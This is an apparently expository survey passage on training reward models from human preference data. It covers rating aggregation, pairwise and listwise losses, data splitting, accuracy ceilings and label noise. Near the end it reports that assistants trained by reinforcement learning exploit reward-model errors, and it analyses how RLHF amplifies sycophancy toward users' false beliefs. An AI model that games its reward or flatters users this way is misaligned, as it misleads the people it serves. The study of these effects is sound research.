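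Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained models on judgements merged in different ways. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender, many of them offensive. About three annotators rated each reply for toxicity and four other qualities on five-point scales. The researchers merged the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven small models with DPO. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' replies from 0 to 1.

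| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | −0.158 |
| One annotator's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

When the researchers converted the five-point ratings to three points, toxicity fell by 0.225, and with two points it fell by 0.198. These drops reflect the effect of discarding detail after collection, because the researchers didn't ask people to rate the replies again on shorter scales. The two-point version also left out all neutral ratings.

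Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. Their results show that the merging rule can change what a model learns, but not why. Averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it hides disagreement as thoroughly as majority voting does.

A simpler explanation is that majority voting works poorly for five-point ratings. If three people rate a reply 1, 3 and 4, no rating is the most common, so the researchers' rule picks one at random. That would explain why majority voting did little better than using one annotator. The amount of data also differed. Annotators gave 5,475 toxicity ratings to 1,761 replies but disagreed about roughly 85% of the replies, so the unanimous set contained only about 260.

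The measure of success also counts lower toxicity as better in every case, with a single language model as the judge, so it can't show whether a model represents minority views more faithfully. In a separate experiment, models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, which is more direct evidence that annotators' opinions carry over into models. But agreement was low within each group too (alpha was 0.38 for both), so merging ratings within a group still hides most of the disagreement.

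Merging makes most sense when a question has a checkable answer and annotators make independent mistakes. When people want different things, a team has to choose whose preferences the assistant should follow, and no merging rule is a neutral way to decide. To tell these cases apart, a team can check whether the same people dissent in the same way across many prompts, and whether they repeat their choices later. Both checks require each annotator's individual judgements, because a merged label doesn't show who chose what.

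### What to keep in a release

Each annotator's original ranking or rating is the most important thing to publish, because nobody can recover it from merged labels. OpenAssistant published only merged ranks and, for ratings such as quality, an average and a count. One reply on its web page has a quality score of 0.416 from three people. If the five points on the scale are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, that score could come from ratings of 2, 3 and 3 or from ratings of 1, 2 and 5.

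A release should also include an identifier, which can be a random code, for the person who made each judgement. OpenAssistant's data identify who wrote each message, but not who ranked or rated it. With identifiers, researchers can estimate reliability, look for consistent differences in taste, and remove a careless annotator's work without collecting everything again. Even with random codes, someone's judgements about religion or politics may reveal their views, so annotators should know what the team will publish.

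A dataset needs to keep ties distinct from missing judgements and from preferences that a tie-breaking rule created. Jha could measure how much such a rule distorted the MultiPref results only because the dataset recorded each annotator's answer.

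## Turning ranks and ratings into a training loss

Training adjusts a reward model's parameters to reduce a loss, a formula that measures how badly the model's scores fit the rankings or ratings. Two teams with identical rankings can end up with different reward models if they use different losses, because each loss uses a different part of the information in a ranking.

### From a thread and a reply to a score

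To score R3 in the nine-message tree, a program joins Q1, R1, Q2 and R3 into one text, with special markers showing where each message starts and who wrote it. It scores R3's sibling, R4, separately, with the same three messages before it. In a minimal example on the web page for *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model*, one of OpenAssistant's reward models, the input is "Hi how are you?" followed by an assistant's greeting, and the output is a single number.

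Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA compute the score from the model's internal state at the marker that ends the reply. The model processes text from left to right, so only this state reflects the whole thread and reply.

Threads also have to be short enough for the model to process. Ouyang and colleagues used models that could process about 2,000 tokens (pieces of words), so they discarded prompts longer than 1,000 tokens and capped replies at the same length. In a conversation tree, a limit like this removes the deepest threads first.

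### The pairwise loss

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that an annotator prefers one reply to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. The best-fitting scores are those that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. Taking the logarithm of each probability turns a product over thousands of pairs into a sum, and reversing the sign makes smaller values better:

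loss = −log sigmoid(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the score of the preferred reply and r_l that of the rejected one. If the preferred reply scores 3 and the rejected one scores 2, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69.

The formula also determines how strongly each pair pushes the two scores apart. The push is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong ordering, which is 27% when the preferred reply scores 1 point higher, 5% when it scores 3 points higher, and 95% when it scores 3 points lower. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model orders differently from the annotators, including any the annotators mislabelled.

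Adding a constant to both scores leaves r_w − r_l unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. Each pair pushes one sibling's score up exactly as far as it pushes the other's down, so no comparison can correct the general level of scores under a prompt. That level depends on what the model happens to compute from the thread. In the test results for Wang's best model, a reply that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. A fixed cut-off for good replies would not work with such a model, but picking the highest-scoring of several siblings would.

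### Keeping the pairs of one ranking together

Ouyang and colleagues averaged the pairwise loss over all the pairs in a ranking of K replies:

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum over pairs of log sigmoid(r_w − r_l)

Their reward model overfit when they shuffled pairs from all the rankings together, because a reply from a ranking of nine could then contribute to eight separate parameter updates in one pass through the data. The model was already prone to overfitting when trained on the data more than once, and repeating replies within a pass had the same effect.

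The solution was to treat the whole ranking as one element of a batch, the group of examples that the model processes before each update. The model scores each of the nine replies once, and the score differences for all 36 pairs contribute to a single update. This also saves computation, since the model doesn't have to process a reply again for every pair it belongs to. Each batch contained 64 rankings, or up to 2,304 pairs.

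Grouping the pairs prevents repeated updates on the same reply. Dividing by the number of pairs gives a ranking of nine replies the same weight as a ranking of four. Without the division, the ranking of nine would count six times as much.

Overfitting remains a problem with newer models. When Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 6,766 pairs, each from a different prompt, more than one pass over the data still made it much worse on held-out pairs.

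### OpenAssistant's extra term

OpenAssistant's team used the same averaged loss on its merged rankings, with an optional term to keep the scores from growing too large. Without that term, the loss for a pair keeps shrinking as the gap between the scores widens, so a model that already orders its training pairs correctly can lower its loss by multiplying every score by ten. This makes its predictions more confident but no more accurate.

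The GitHub user shahules786 posted code in 2023 for a loss of this type. It adds the following penalty to each pair:

penalty = β × (r_w² + r_l²) / 2

The developer chooses β. If β is 0.01, scores of 2 and 1 add 0.025 to the loss, while scores of 102 and 101 add 103. If the model were trained on a single pair with this β, the gap between the two scores would stop growing at about 3.9, where the model predicts the annotator's choice with 98% confidence.

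A penalty like this fixes the general level of the scores, but it doesn't make them comparable between prompts. The penalty over all the pairs in a ranking is smallest when the siblings' scores average zero, so it would pull the average towards zero whether a prompt's four replies were all excellent or all terrible.

The reward model on OpenAssistant's web page was trained on the project's own messages in English, Spanish, German and French, plus five other datasets. These included a tenth of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and half of HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion. A HellaSwag question has one right ending and three unordered wrong ones, so it doesn't provide a full ranking.

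### One ranking under three losses

The merged ranking in the running example is A B C D. If a reward model scores these replies 2, 1, 0 and −1, the three neighbouring pairs each have a score gap of 1 and a loss of 0.313. A–C and B–D each have a gap of 2 and a loss of 0.127, and A–D has a gap of 3 and a loss of 0.049. The average loss over all six pairs is 0.207.

If annotators had picked only the best reply, the data would contain just A's three pairs. Their average loss is (0.313 + 0.127 + 0.049) / 3 = 0.163.

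The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of the four replies, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. At each step, the chance of picking a reply is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over the replies still available. In the example, the chances of picking A, then B, then C are 64.4%, 66.5% and 73.1%. Their product, 31.3%, is the probability of the whole ranking, and its negative logarithm is 1.161.

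The Plackett–Luce figure is much larger than the others because it is a total for the whole ranking, while 0.207 and 0.163 are averages per pair. Even the two averages cover different pairs. Best-against-rest comes out lower because it leaves out B–C and C–D, two of the three closest pairs. It is more useful to see how each loss changes when the model makes a mistake:

| Scores of A, B, C, D | Average pairwise | Best against rest | Plackett–Luce |
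|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, −1 (correct order) | 0.207 | 0.163 | 1.161 |
| 1, 2, 0, −1 (top two swapped) | 0.374 | 0.584 | 1.923 |
| 2, 1, −1, 0 (bottom two swapped) | 0.374 | 0.163 | 2.161 |
| 2, −1, 0, 1 (B, C and D reversed) | 0.874 | 0.163 | 4.161 |
| All equal | 0.693 | 0.693 | 3.178 |

The best-against-rest loss stays at 0.163 however badly the model orders B, C and D. This can matter even if the reward model will only be used to pick the best of N replies, because all N replies to a hard prompt may be mediocre, and the model has had no training in telling mediocre replies apart.

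The average pairwise loss penalizes swaps at the top and bottom equally. Plackett–Luce penalizes the bottom swap slightly more here, because overrating B in the top swap makes the first choice (A) less likely but the second choice (B) more likely. Plackett–Luce also gives longer rankings more weight. When all scores are equal, its total loss is 12.8 for nine replies and 3.2 for four, so a ranking of nine starts out counting about four times as much.

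The three losses are identical when a set has two sibling replies. Most of OpenAssistant's sets had two replies under its published settings, so the choice of loss would have made little difference there.

### Using the strength of a preference

The plain pairwise loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. For its Llama 2 models, Meta subtracted a margin m that grows with the strength of the preference, as Wang and colleagues describe:

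margin loss = −log sigmoid(r_w − r_l − m)

Wang and colleagues propose multiplying the loss by m instead:

scaled loss = −m × log sigmoid(r_w − r_l)

In their experiments, m was 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The scaled loss therefore has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times. The table shows some of the cases they worked through:

| Lead of the preferred reply | Annotators' label | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
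|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Slightly better | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1 | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | Slightly better | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −3 | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss can be 2.13 both when the model orders a "much better" pair correctly but with too small a lead and when it orders a "slightly better" pair wrongly. A developer who cares mainly about the order would not want to treat these alike. The margin also changes what the scores mean, since a score lead of 1 no longer corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred.

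The scaled loss gives slight preferences less influence. Wang and colleagues expect this to make the loss more robust to annotators' errors, which they think are more common among slight preferences. The memory study described earlier supports this, since people repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones.

### Ratings as targets

A rating can serve as the target for a reward model's score. The usual loss is the squared error, (score − rating)², and training this way is called regression. Regression doesn't require sibling replies, because each reply has its own target. It also fixes the zero point of the scores, so a 4 means the same under every prompt, as long as annotators use the scale consistently.

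Regression and the pairwise loss can favour different models. If two siblings have ratings of 4 and 3, a model that scores them 3.4 and 3.5 has an average squared error of about 0.3, even though it puts them in the wrong order. A model that scores them 2 and 1 gets both the order and the distance right but has an average squared error of 4. The pairwise loss is lower for the second model, at 0.31 compared with 0.74 for the first.

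Regression uses part of the model's capacity to learn how good replies to a given prompt tend to be, which helps with filtering but doesn't help it choose between replies to the same prompt.

### Ties and vote shares

Most teams drop tied pairs before training, but a tie can also count as half a vote for each reply. The loss is then smallest when the two replies' scores are equal, so training moves the scores closer together.

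The same idea works for split votes. If a share p of the annotators preferred the first reply, the loss is

−p × log sigmoid(r_1 − r_2) − (1 − p) × log sigmoid(r_2 − r_1)

A vote share used as the training label is called a soft target. In the running example, two of the three annotators preferred A to B. A majority label would keep pushing A's score further above B's. With a soft target of 2/3, the loss is lowest when the gap is log 2, or about 0.69, where the model predicts a 67% preference for A. The loss rises if the gap grows beyond that.

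Training on vote shares gives the same total loss as adding up the pairwise losses for each annotator's vote. A team that has kept the individual rankings can therefore train on all of them without merging them. It should still process all the rankings of one set of sibling replies together, for the same reason that OpenAI grouped its pairs.

Three votes give a rough estimate of what people in general prefer. If 67% of all possible annotators would choose A, a panel of three will be unanimous about a third of the time, and with a unanimous vote the loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the two replies' scores.

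Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared vote shares with majority labels in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* by training Llama models on four datasets with split votes. Vote shares gave higher accuracy on RewardBench in four of six comparisons with their smallest and largest models. Both exceptions came from the smallest model, which has about a billion parameters. Trained on MultiPref, it scored 58.6% with majority labels and 44.7% with vote shares, which is worse than guessing.

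Vote shares had a clearer advantage in how well the models' confidence matched the results. They gave a better Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, in five of the six comparisons. The researchers discarded pairs with tied votes, so these models never trained on the clearest examples of two replies that deserve similar scores.

### The same replies under different losses

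Comparisons between losses are usually confounded by differences in the data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* avoids much of this problem because the same annotators rated and compared the same replies. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model with each loss and tested it on RewardBench:

| Loss | Trained from scratch | Trained after regression |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
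| Plain pairwise | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Pairwise with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled pairwise | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The researchers conclude that a loss should use everything the annotators recorded, including the strength of each preference. The margin loss does this too, but its average score was the same as the plain loss's. It scored higher on safety (94.6 against 90.5) and lower on reasoning (94.8 against 97.9).

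The comparison is also not perfectly matched, because the pairwise models trained on fewer examples after the team removed near-ties and pairs on which annotators disagreed widely. For each loss, the team tested four saved versions of the model on RewardBench and reported the best one. This raises all the scores a little and makes gaps of a few tenths of a point hard to interpret.

In another experiment, the team converted the ratings into pairs and trained the regression model further on those, again with the scaled loss. The model scored 92.9, no better than before. The improvement to 93.7 therefore seems to have come from new information in the annotators' direct comparisons, rather than from a second round of training with a different loss.

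The choice among pairwise losses mattered even less when the team trained assistants directly on the preferences with DPO. The assistants scored 52.8 on Arena-Hard with the plain version, 52.6 with the margin version and 52.9 with the scaled version, and each score had a margin of error of nearly three points.

### Predicting a whole distribution of ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, which shows how uncertain a reply's rating is in a way that a single score can't. It needs no new output layer, because a language model already computes a probability for each digit as the next token. The loss for a pair of replies is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all rating combinations in which the preferred reply gets the higher rating.

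For instance, the model might assign equal probability to ratings of 7 and 8 for the preferred reply, and to 5 and 7 for the rejected one. The preferred reply is ahead in three of the four combinations, so the probability is 75% and the loss is 0.29. In the fourth combination both replies get a 7, and this tie does not add to the probability. When a single score is needed, the model uses the average rating, weighted by probability.

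With the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the new loss beat the plain pairwise loss by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. This is a fairer measure of the benefit than the 2.9 to 7.4 points in the paper's abstract, which come from comparisons with other reward models. In a separate test on role-play, the new loss was only 0.1 to 0.2 points better than a pairwise loss with a margin.

The gains were larger when the researchers added labels marking replies as good, normal or bad. Training moved the probability towards 7–9 for good replies, 4–6 for normal ones and 1–3 for bad ones. The role-play score rose from 64.3 to 65.4, and from 68.1 to 70.2 when the training data also included general conversations. The labels add information that the pairwise models didn't have, so we can't attribute this gain to the loss alone.

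The results were mixed on general data, where AI had supplied most of the quality labels and humans had corrected some. The 32-billion-parameter model improved from 66.1 to 67.3 on a test of verifiable correctness but fell from 91.3 to 88.9 on RewardBench. The researchers suspect errors in the labels.

The quality labels reduced the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy from 10.6 points to 5.2. The untrained Qwen model had a gap of 26.7 points. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with the ordinary pairwise loss.

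### Separating low quality from disagreement

As explained earlier, the Bradley–Terry model can't tell indifference from an even split between firm preferences. Fang and colleagues tried to separate the two with a model that predicts two numbers for each reply, an average value r and a spread s. The chance that the first reply wins is

Φ((r_1 − r_2) / √(s_1² + s_2²))

where Φ converts a number into a probability along the normal curve. A large spread means that people's opinions of the reply vary widely.

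Preference pairs alone can't determine both a reply's average and its spread, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the model's predictions the same. Fang and colleagues prove that two quality thresholds are enough to fix the values. If the thresholds are at −1 and 1, a reply that 84% of people place above the lower one and 16% above the upper one must have an average of 0 and a spread of 1. A second reply with shares of 69% and 31% also has an average of 0, so a direct vote between the two would be even. But its spread is 2, as might happen with a religious reply to a grieving user.

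In the experiments, the threshold labels came from models rather than people. The researchers used either Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong existing reward model, or one of two DeepSeek language models. They labelled replies according to whether they scored in the bottom quarter, the middle half or the top quarter. The table gives the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter reward models on RewardBench and on PPE Preference, a benchmark of human votes:

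| Training method | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: human votes | HelpSteer2: RewardBench | HelpSteer2: human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 69.0% | 59.9% | 85.1% | 60.0% |
| Vote shares | 72.6% | 60.4% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
| Average and spread | 78.3% | 60.9% | 88.2% | 60.4% |
| Average and spread, with thresholds | 80.7–83.1% | 60.5–61.3% | 87.6–88.8% | 61.3–61.8% |

The gains over vote shares are large for MultiPref on RewardBench, but at most 1.4 points on human votes. Some of the improvement may come from copying a stronger model, since Skywork's accuracy on RewardBench is 93.1%. Copying can't explain all of it, because the reward models trained with labels from the weaker DeepSeek model scored higher than DeepSeek's 81.7%. A fairer test would train an ordinary reward model on the same threshold labels.

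The experiments also don't show that the predicted spread measures human disagreement, because each reply got one label from one model rather than labels from several people. Asking several annotators whether each reply is bad, acceptable or good would be closer to the theory. OpenAssistant's separate quality ratings could have served this purpose if the project had released them individually.

Fang and colleagues also used the MultiPref reward models to train assistants by reinforcement learning, and judged the results with another reward model. Assistants trained with majority labels, or with an average and spread but no thresholds, soon got worse as they learned to exploit the reward model's errors. The researchers report no such quick decline for vote shares, and training with the threshold models stayed stable throughout. When picking the best of many replies, lowering the scores of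 those with a large predicted spread helped. This makes the choice safer but also penalizes replies that some people love and others dislike.

### Splitting the data by tree

Testing whether a reward model generalizes requires data it hasn't seen. Splitting a conversation tree's pairs at random doesn't provide this. If A–B and B–C are in the training set and A–C is in the test set, the model has already seen both test replies and can infer their order from the other two pairs.

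Keeping each ranking whole removes that problem but not the overlap between threads. In the nine-message tree, the inputs for R3 and R4 both begin with Q1 and R1. A model trained on R1 and R2 has already seen Q1 and R1 and learned how annotators judged R1. If a team randomly put 10% of all pairs in the test set, about 99% of test pairs from trees like this would have at least one training pair from the same tree.

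The remedy is to assign each whole tree to either training or testing before extracting any threads or pairs. These steps are easy to do in the wrong order. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst* includes a function that downloads OpenAssistant's trees and has a default split ratio of 0.95, and the same file turns a single tree into several conversations. Applying that ratio to the conversations instead of the trees would put threads from the same tree in both the training and test sets.

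Different trees can overlap too, for example when two volunteers ask nearly the same question. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt. They also split their data by user, so no user had prompts in both the training and test sets. For OpenAssistant, a stricter test would also split the data by who wrote the replies. Otherwise a model could do well by recognizing the style of a volunteer whose replies are usually preferred.

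Prompts from public benchmarks can also leak into training data. After submitting their paper, Wang and colleagues learned that 42 of their training prompts shared a run of seven words with a RewardBench prompt. When they removed those prompts and trained again, the best score in the table above fell from 93.7 to 93.3, a drop as large as some of the differences between losses.

### Weighting sets and trees

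Large sibling sets can dominate training even when the split is clean. A set of 16 replies contains 120 pairs, as many as 120 sets of two. Consider a dataset with just two trees, the deep nine-message tree with three sets of two replies, and the wide one with eight replies to a single prompt:

| What counts equally | Weight of the deep tree | Weight of the wide tree |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair | 10% | 90% |
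| Each set of siblings | 75% | 25% |
| Each tree | 50% | 50% |

OpenAI divides each set's loss by its number of pairs, so every set counts equally. In a branching dataset, this favours trees with many small sets. To make trees count equally, a team also has to divide by the number of sets in the tree.

The best weights depend on how much new information each pair adds. With a correlation of 0.3 within trees, the earlier correction for correlated judgements would count the wide tree's 28 pairs as about 3.1 independent pairs and the deep tree's three as about 1.9. The wide tree should then get about 62% of the weight. Its share should be 90% if there is no correlation and 50% if the correlation is perfect.

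The choice between averaging over pairs and averaging over trees also affects test results. A model that does well on a few prompts with many replies but poorly on most others will have higher accuracy averaged over pairs than over trees. Reporting both accuracies would show this difference.

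## How reliable the reward model can be, given the agreement

If 80% of annotators would choose R1 over its sibling R2, the best guess about any one annotator is R1, and that guess will be wrong 20% of the time. More training can't reduce this error unless the annotator's identity is also an input to the model. A dataset's accuracy ceiling is the share of annotators who would choose the more popular reply in each pair, averaged over all pairs. Few teams can compute this ceiling directly, because most pairs have only one to three judgements, but they can estimate a range for it from the rate at which two annotators agree.

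### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose the annotators are interchangeable, meaning that those who judge a pair are a random draw from one pool. They judge independently and can't call a tie. For one pair, let q be the share of the pool that would choose the more popular reply, and let d = 2q − 1 be that reply's lead. A share of 80% is a lead of 0.6. Two annotators agree if both choose the popular reply or both choose the other one, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². Written with the lead:

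agreement on the pair = (1 + d²) / 2

best accuracy on the pair = (1 + d) / 2

An overall agreement rate of a therefore fixes the average of d² at 2a − 1. The ceiling depends on the average of d instead. Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so the average of d is at least 2a − 1. And since the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, the average of d is at most √(2a − 1). This gives

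a ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the highest accuracy a reward model could reach in predicting one contractor's choice was between 73% and 84%.

In the lower-end case, all annotators agree on 45% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 55%. A perfect model gets all of the agreed pairs and half of the others right, for an accuracy of 73%. In the upper-end case, annotators split 84% to 16% on every pair. A perfect model always picks the majority's side, so it is right 84% of the time.

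Taking the majority vote of three annotators raises the upper figure to 93%, because the majority usually matches what most of the pool prefers. The lower figure stays at 73%, because the majority of random votes is also random.

| Agreement between two annotators | Ceiling for one annotator's label | Ceiling for a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65–77% | 65–87% |
| 72.6% | 73–84% | 73–93% |
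| 77.3% | 77–87% | 77–95% |
| 85% | 85–92% | 85–98% |

Three judgements per pair are too few to tell which end of the range applies, because at 72.6% agreement three annotators would be unanimous on 59% of pairs in both extreme cases. Four judgements are enough, because two-against-two splits would make up 21% of pairs in the coin-flip case and 11% if every pair is equally contested. OpenAssistant required three rankings for each set of siblings, which is one too few for this test, and did not release them separately.

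*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives some evidence about where real data fall in this range. It held out one annotator's judgement of each HelpSteer3 pair and kept the pairs on which all the other annotators favoured the same reply. The held-out judgement matched theirs 3.65 percentage points more often when their preferences were strong than when they were weak. So the pairs are not all equally contested, but a gap this small rules out little of the range. NVIDIA had already filtered out many outlying judgements, which probably made the gap smaller.

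Ceilings based on panels also need care. In *TASTE* (2026), five designers judged each pair of AI-generated graphics, and an average of 74.1% of the panel sided with the majority. The paper treats this figure as one designer's accuracy against the other four, and considers any model accuracy above 78% suspicious. But each designer's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people choosing at random would score 69% by the same formula. If every pair were equally contested, a perfect model could match the panel's majority about 82% of the time without any data leakage.

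### Measured accuracy beside agreement

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models had merely learned the habits of particular contractors. They split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% (±0.4 points) on judgements by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% (±0.9) on those by the held-out group.

The first figure is almost the same as the 72.6% agreement between contractors, so the model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would. How good that is depends on the mix of clear and contested pairs, which is unknown. If contractors disagreed only on pairs where they chose at random, the model ordered more than 99% of the clear pairs correctly. If every pair was equally contested, it matched the majority's preference on only 83% of pairs. For new annotators from the same pool, even the lower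 end of the range left the model about three points of room to improve.

The 69.6% is not comparable to the 77.3% agreement among OpenAI's held-out contractors. Those contractors were hired separately, whereas the left-out fifth in this experiment came from the contractors who produced the training data.

Anthropic's 63% can't go into the formula because it compares the company's researchers with its crowdworkers. It gives a minimum for the best possible model's accuracy, since a researcher can predict a crowdworker's choice 63% of the time, but it gives no maximum. If all crowdworkers agreed with one another on every pair, and so did all researchers, but the two groups favoured opposite replies on 37% of pairs, agreement between the groups would be 63%, yet a model could predict the crowdworkers perfectly.

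On those 320 comparisons, Bai and colleagues' reward model agreed with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did, as one would expect of a model trained on crowdworkers' choices. The largest model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The model's accuracy was nearly constant after the first turn, but it can't be compared with agreement because the team didn't measure agreement by turn.

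OpenAssistant has no accuracy figure that can be compared with agreement among its volunteers, because that agreement is unknown and the project's training log, open-assistant, doesn't state final results. The log only charts accuracy on the project's own exported data, on an axis marked from 0.75 to 0.9. The clearest outside figure comes from *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024), which tested one of OpenAssistant's small reward models, with 1.4 billion parameters, on Anthropic's data after GPT-4 had relabelled it. The model picked the preferred reply 59.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This shows that the model transferred poorly to another dataset and another judge, but it doesn't measure how well the model learned the volunteers' rankings.

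### What random errors do to a reward model

A model can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on, because random errors partly cancel out across similar examples. If 90% of people prefer one kind of reply, reversing 10% of the labels at random still leaves 82% in favour of that kind, and reversing 30% leaves 66%. The majority preference doesn't change until half the labels are reversed, so with enough data the model should still learn the same order.

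Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 90% preference corresponds to a score gap of 2.2 points. Reversing 10% of the labels lowers the preference to 82% and the gap to 1.5, and reversing 30% lowers them to 66% and 0.7. The model also needs more data to learn the weaker preference. By a standard approximation, the amount grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2s)², where s is the share of reversed labels. The factor is about 1.6 when 10% are reversed and 6 when 30% are.

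Experiments broadly agree with this arithmetic. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that moderate label flipping barely affected reward models' accuracy but reduced their confidence. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the test on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF with two small models, of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Reversing 16% halved the smaller model's average score gap, and reversing 33% halved the larger model's.

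Wu interprets the shrinking gap as damage that doesn't show up in accuracy. But part of the shrinkage is correct, because a model trained on less consistent labels should be less certain. In the 90% example, the gap would halve with about 19% of labels reversed, even for a model that learned perfectly. Shrinking every score by the same factor also wouldn't change which reply best-of-N picks.

Best-of-N did get worse, which is more worrying. Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, used the corrupted models to select among them, and scored the selections with the model trained on clean labels. The improvement shrank as corruption rose and disappeared at 50%. Yet the corrupted models' own scores for their selections kept rising with N, so a developer who saw only those scores would have believed the method was working. Because the clean model was itself a reward model trained on the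 same dataset, the test measures how far the corrupted models diverged from it, not what people would prefer.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested graded labels. Replacing half the training labels with random ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%, and replacing all of them lowered it to 53.2%. Accuracy fell least on safety questions, perhaps because the better reply is more obvious there.

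Real errors are less evenly spread than these artificial ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, so some kinds of request may have too few consistent labels to learn from even if the whole dataset has plenty. Wu tested uneven errors by reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed what the models had learned. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is surprising, because labels on nearly equal replies should contain the least information. Reversing every label in a group teaches a consistent wrong rule instead of adding random noise, but that applies to both groups. The result needs repeating before anyone designs a project around it.

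Errors can also enter after the annotator has chosen. Wu had 50 people compare replies and, on four of their 20 comparisons, showed them the reply they had rejected and asked why they had preferred it. They didn't object in 91% of these cases. Asking for written reasons is therefore weak protection against a program that records choices the wrong way round. Wu reports one such mistake, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples.

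### Relabelling experiments

Another way to study label errors is to replace suspicious labels and see whether the trained assistant improves. Liu, Yi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each HH-RLHF pair four times. They kept a pair if at least three verdicts agreed, and removed empty, repeated, toxic and undecided pairs. Among the training pairs they kept, GPT-4 confirmed 51,714 labels and reversed 20,938 (29%).

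The reversal rate depended on which model had written the replies. In the helpfulness test sets, GPT-4 reversed 24% of labels for replies from Anthropic's initial model, 32% for replies selected by an early reward model, and 45% for replies from assistants trained with reinforcement learning. This fits the earlier observation that better replies are harder to tell apart. If so, a ceiling estimated from a project's early replies will be too high for the better replies it produces later.

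Two assistants trained with DPO on the relabelled data had higher average scores on the mixed test set than those trained on the original data: −9.4 instead of −10.1 for one, and −9.0 instead of −9.3 for the other. *RLTHF* (2025) also got better assistants after reversing the labels that a trained model disagreed with, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a summarization dataset.

These experiments show that using a model to reverse many of the original labels can improve results, but not that a quarter of the annotators' choices were mistakes. The judge in the first experiment, Starling-34B, is a reward model trained on language models' rankings, so it may favor the same kinds of replies as GPT-4. The printed prompt also always put the originally preferred reply first, so position bias could have raised or lowered the number of reversals. A fairer test would have people compare the two assistants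 without knowing which labels had changed.

### Shared bias doesn't average out

Collecting more annotations does not average out a taste that annotators share, as it would random error. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 55% of annotators prefer a reply that agrees with it to one that corrects it. Collecting more pairs makes the model's estimate of that 55% more precise. Collecting more votes per pair exaggerates the preference if the team trains on majority labels, because a majority of three annotators favours the agreeing reply 57% of the time and a majority of 101 does so 84% of the time.

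Test accuracy can't reveal the problem either. If the same annotators labeled the test set, a model that has learned their bias predicts those labels better than one that hasn't.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes earlier evidence that this taste is real: in existing preference data, people tend to prefer replies that match the user's views. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens next. (Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is wrong.) In the idealized version of reinforcement learning they study, training multiplies the probability of each reply by

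e^(β × score)

and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the original assistant. They prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated, among the original assistant's replies, with this multiplier. When β is small, an agreeing reply only has to score higher on average than a correcting one.

A 55% preference among annotators for replies that agree with the false belief is a gap of only 0.2 points. If an assistant starts out agreeing 30% of the time and nothing else affects the scores, it would agree 34% of the time with β at 1, 54% at 5 and 96% at 20. A β of 20 corresponds to a penalty coefficient of 0.05, which is an ordinary setting, although real training usually stops well short of this theoretical endpoint. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a tiny gap is enough. With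 four replies, at least one would agree 76% of the time, and best-of-N would then select one that agrees.

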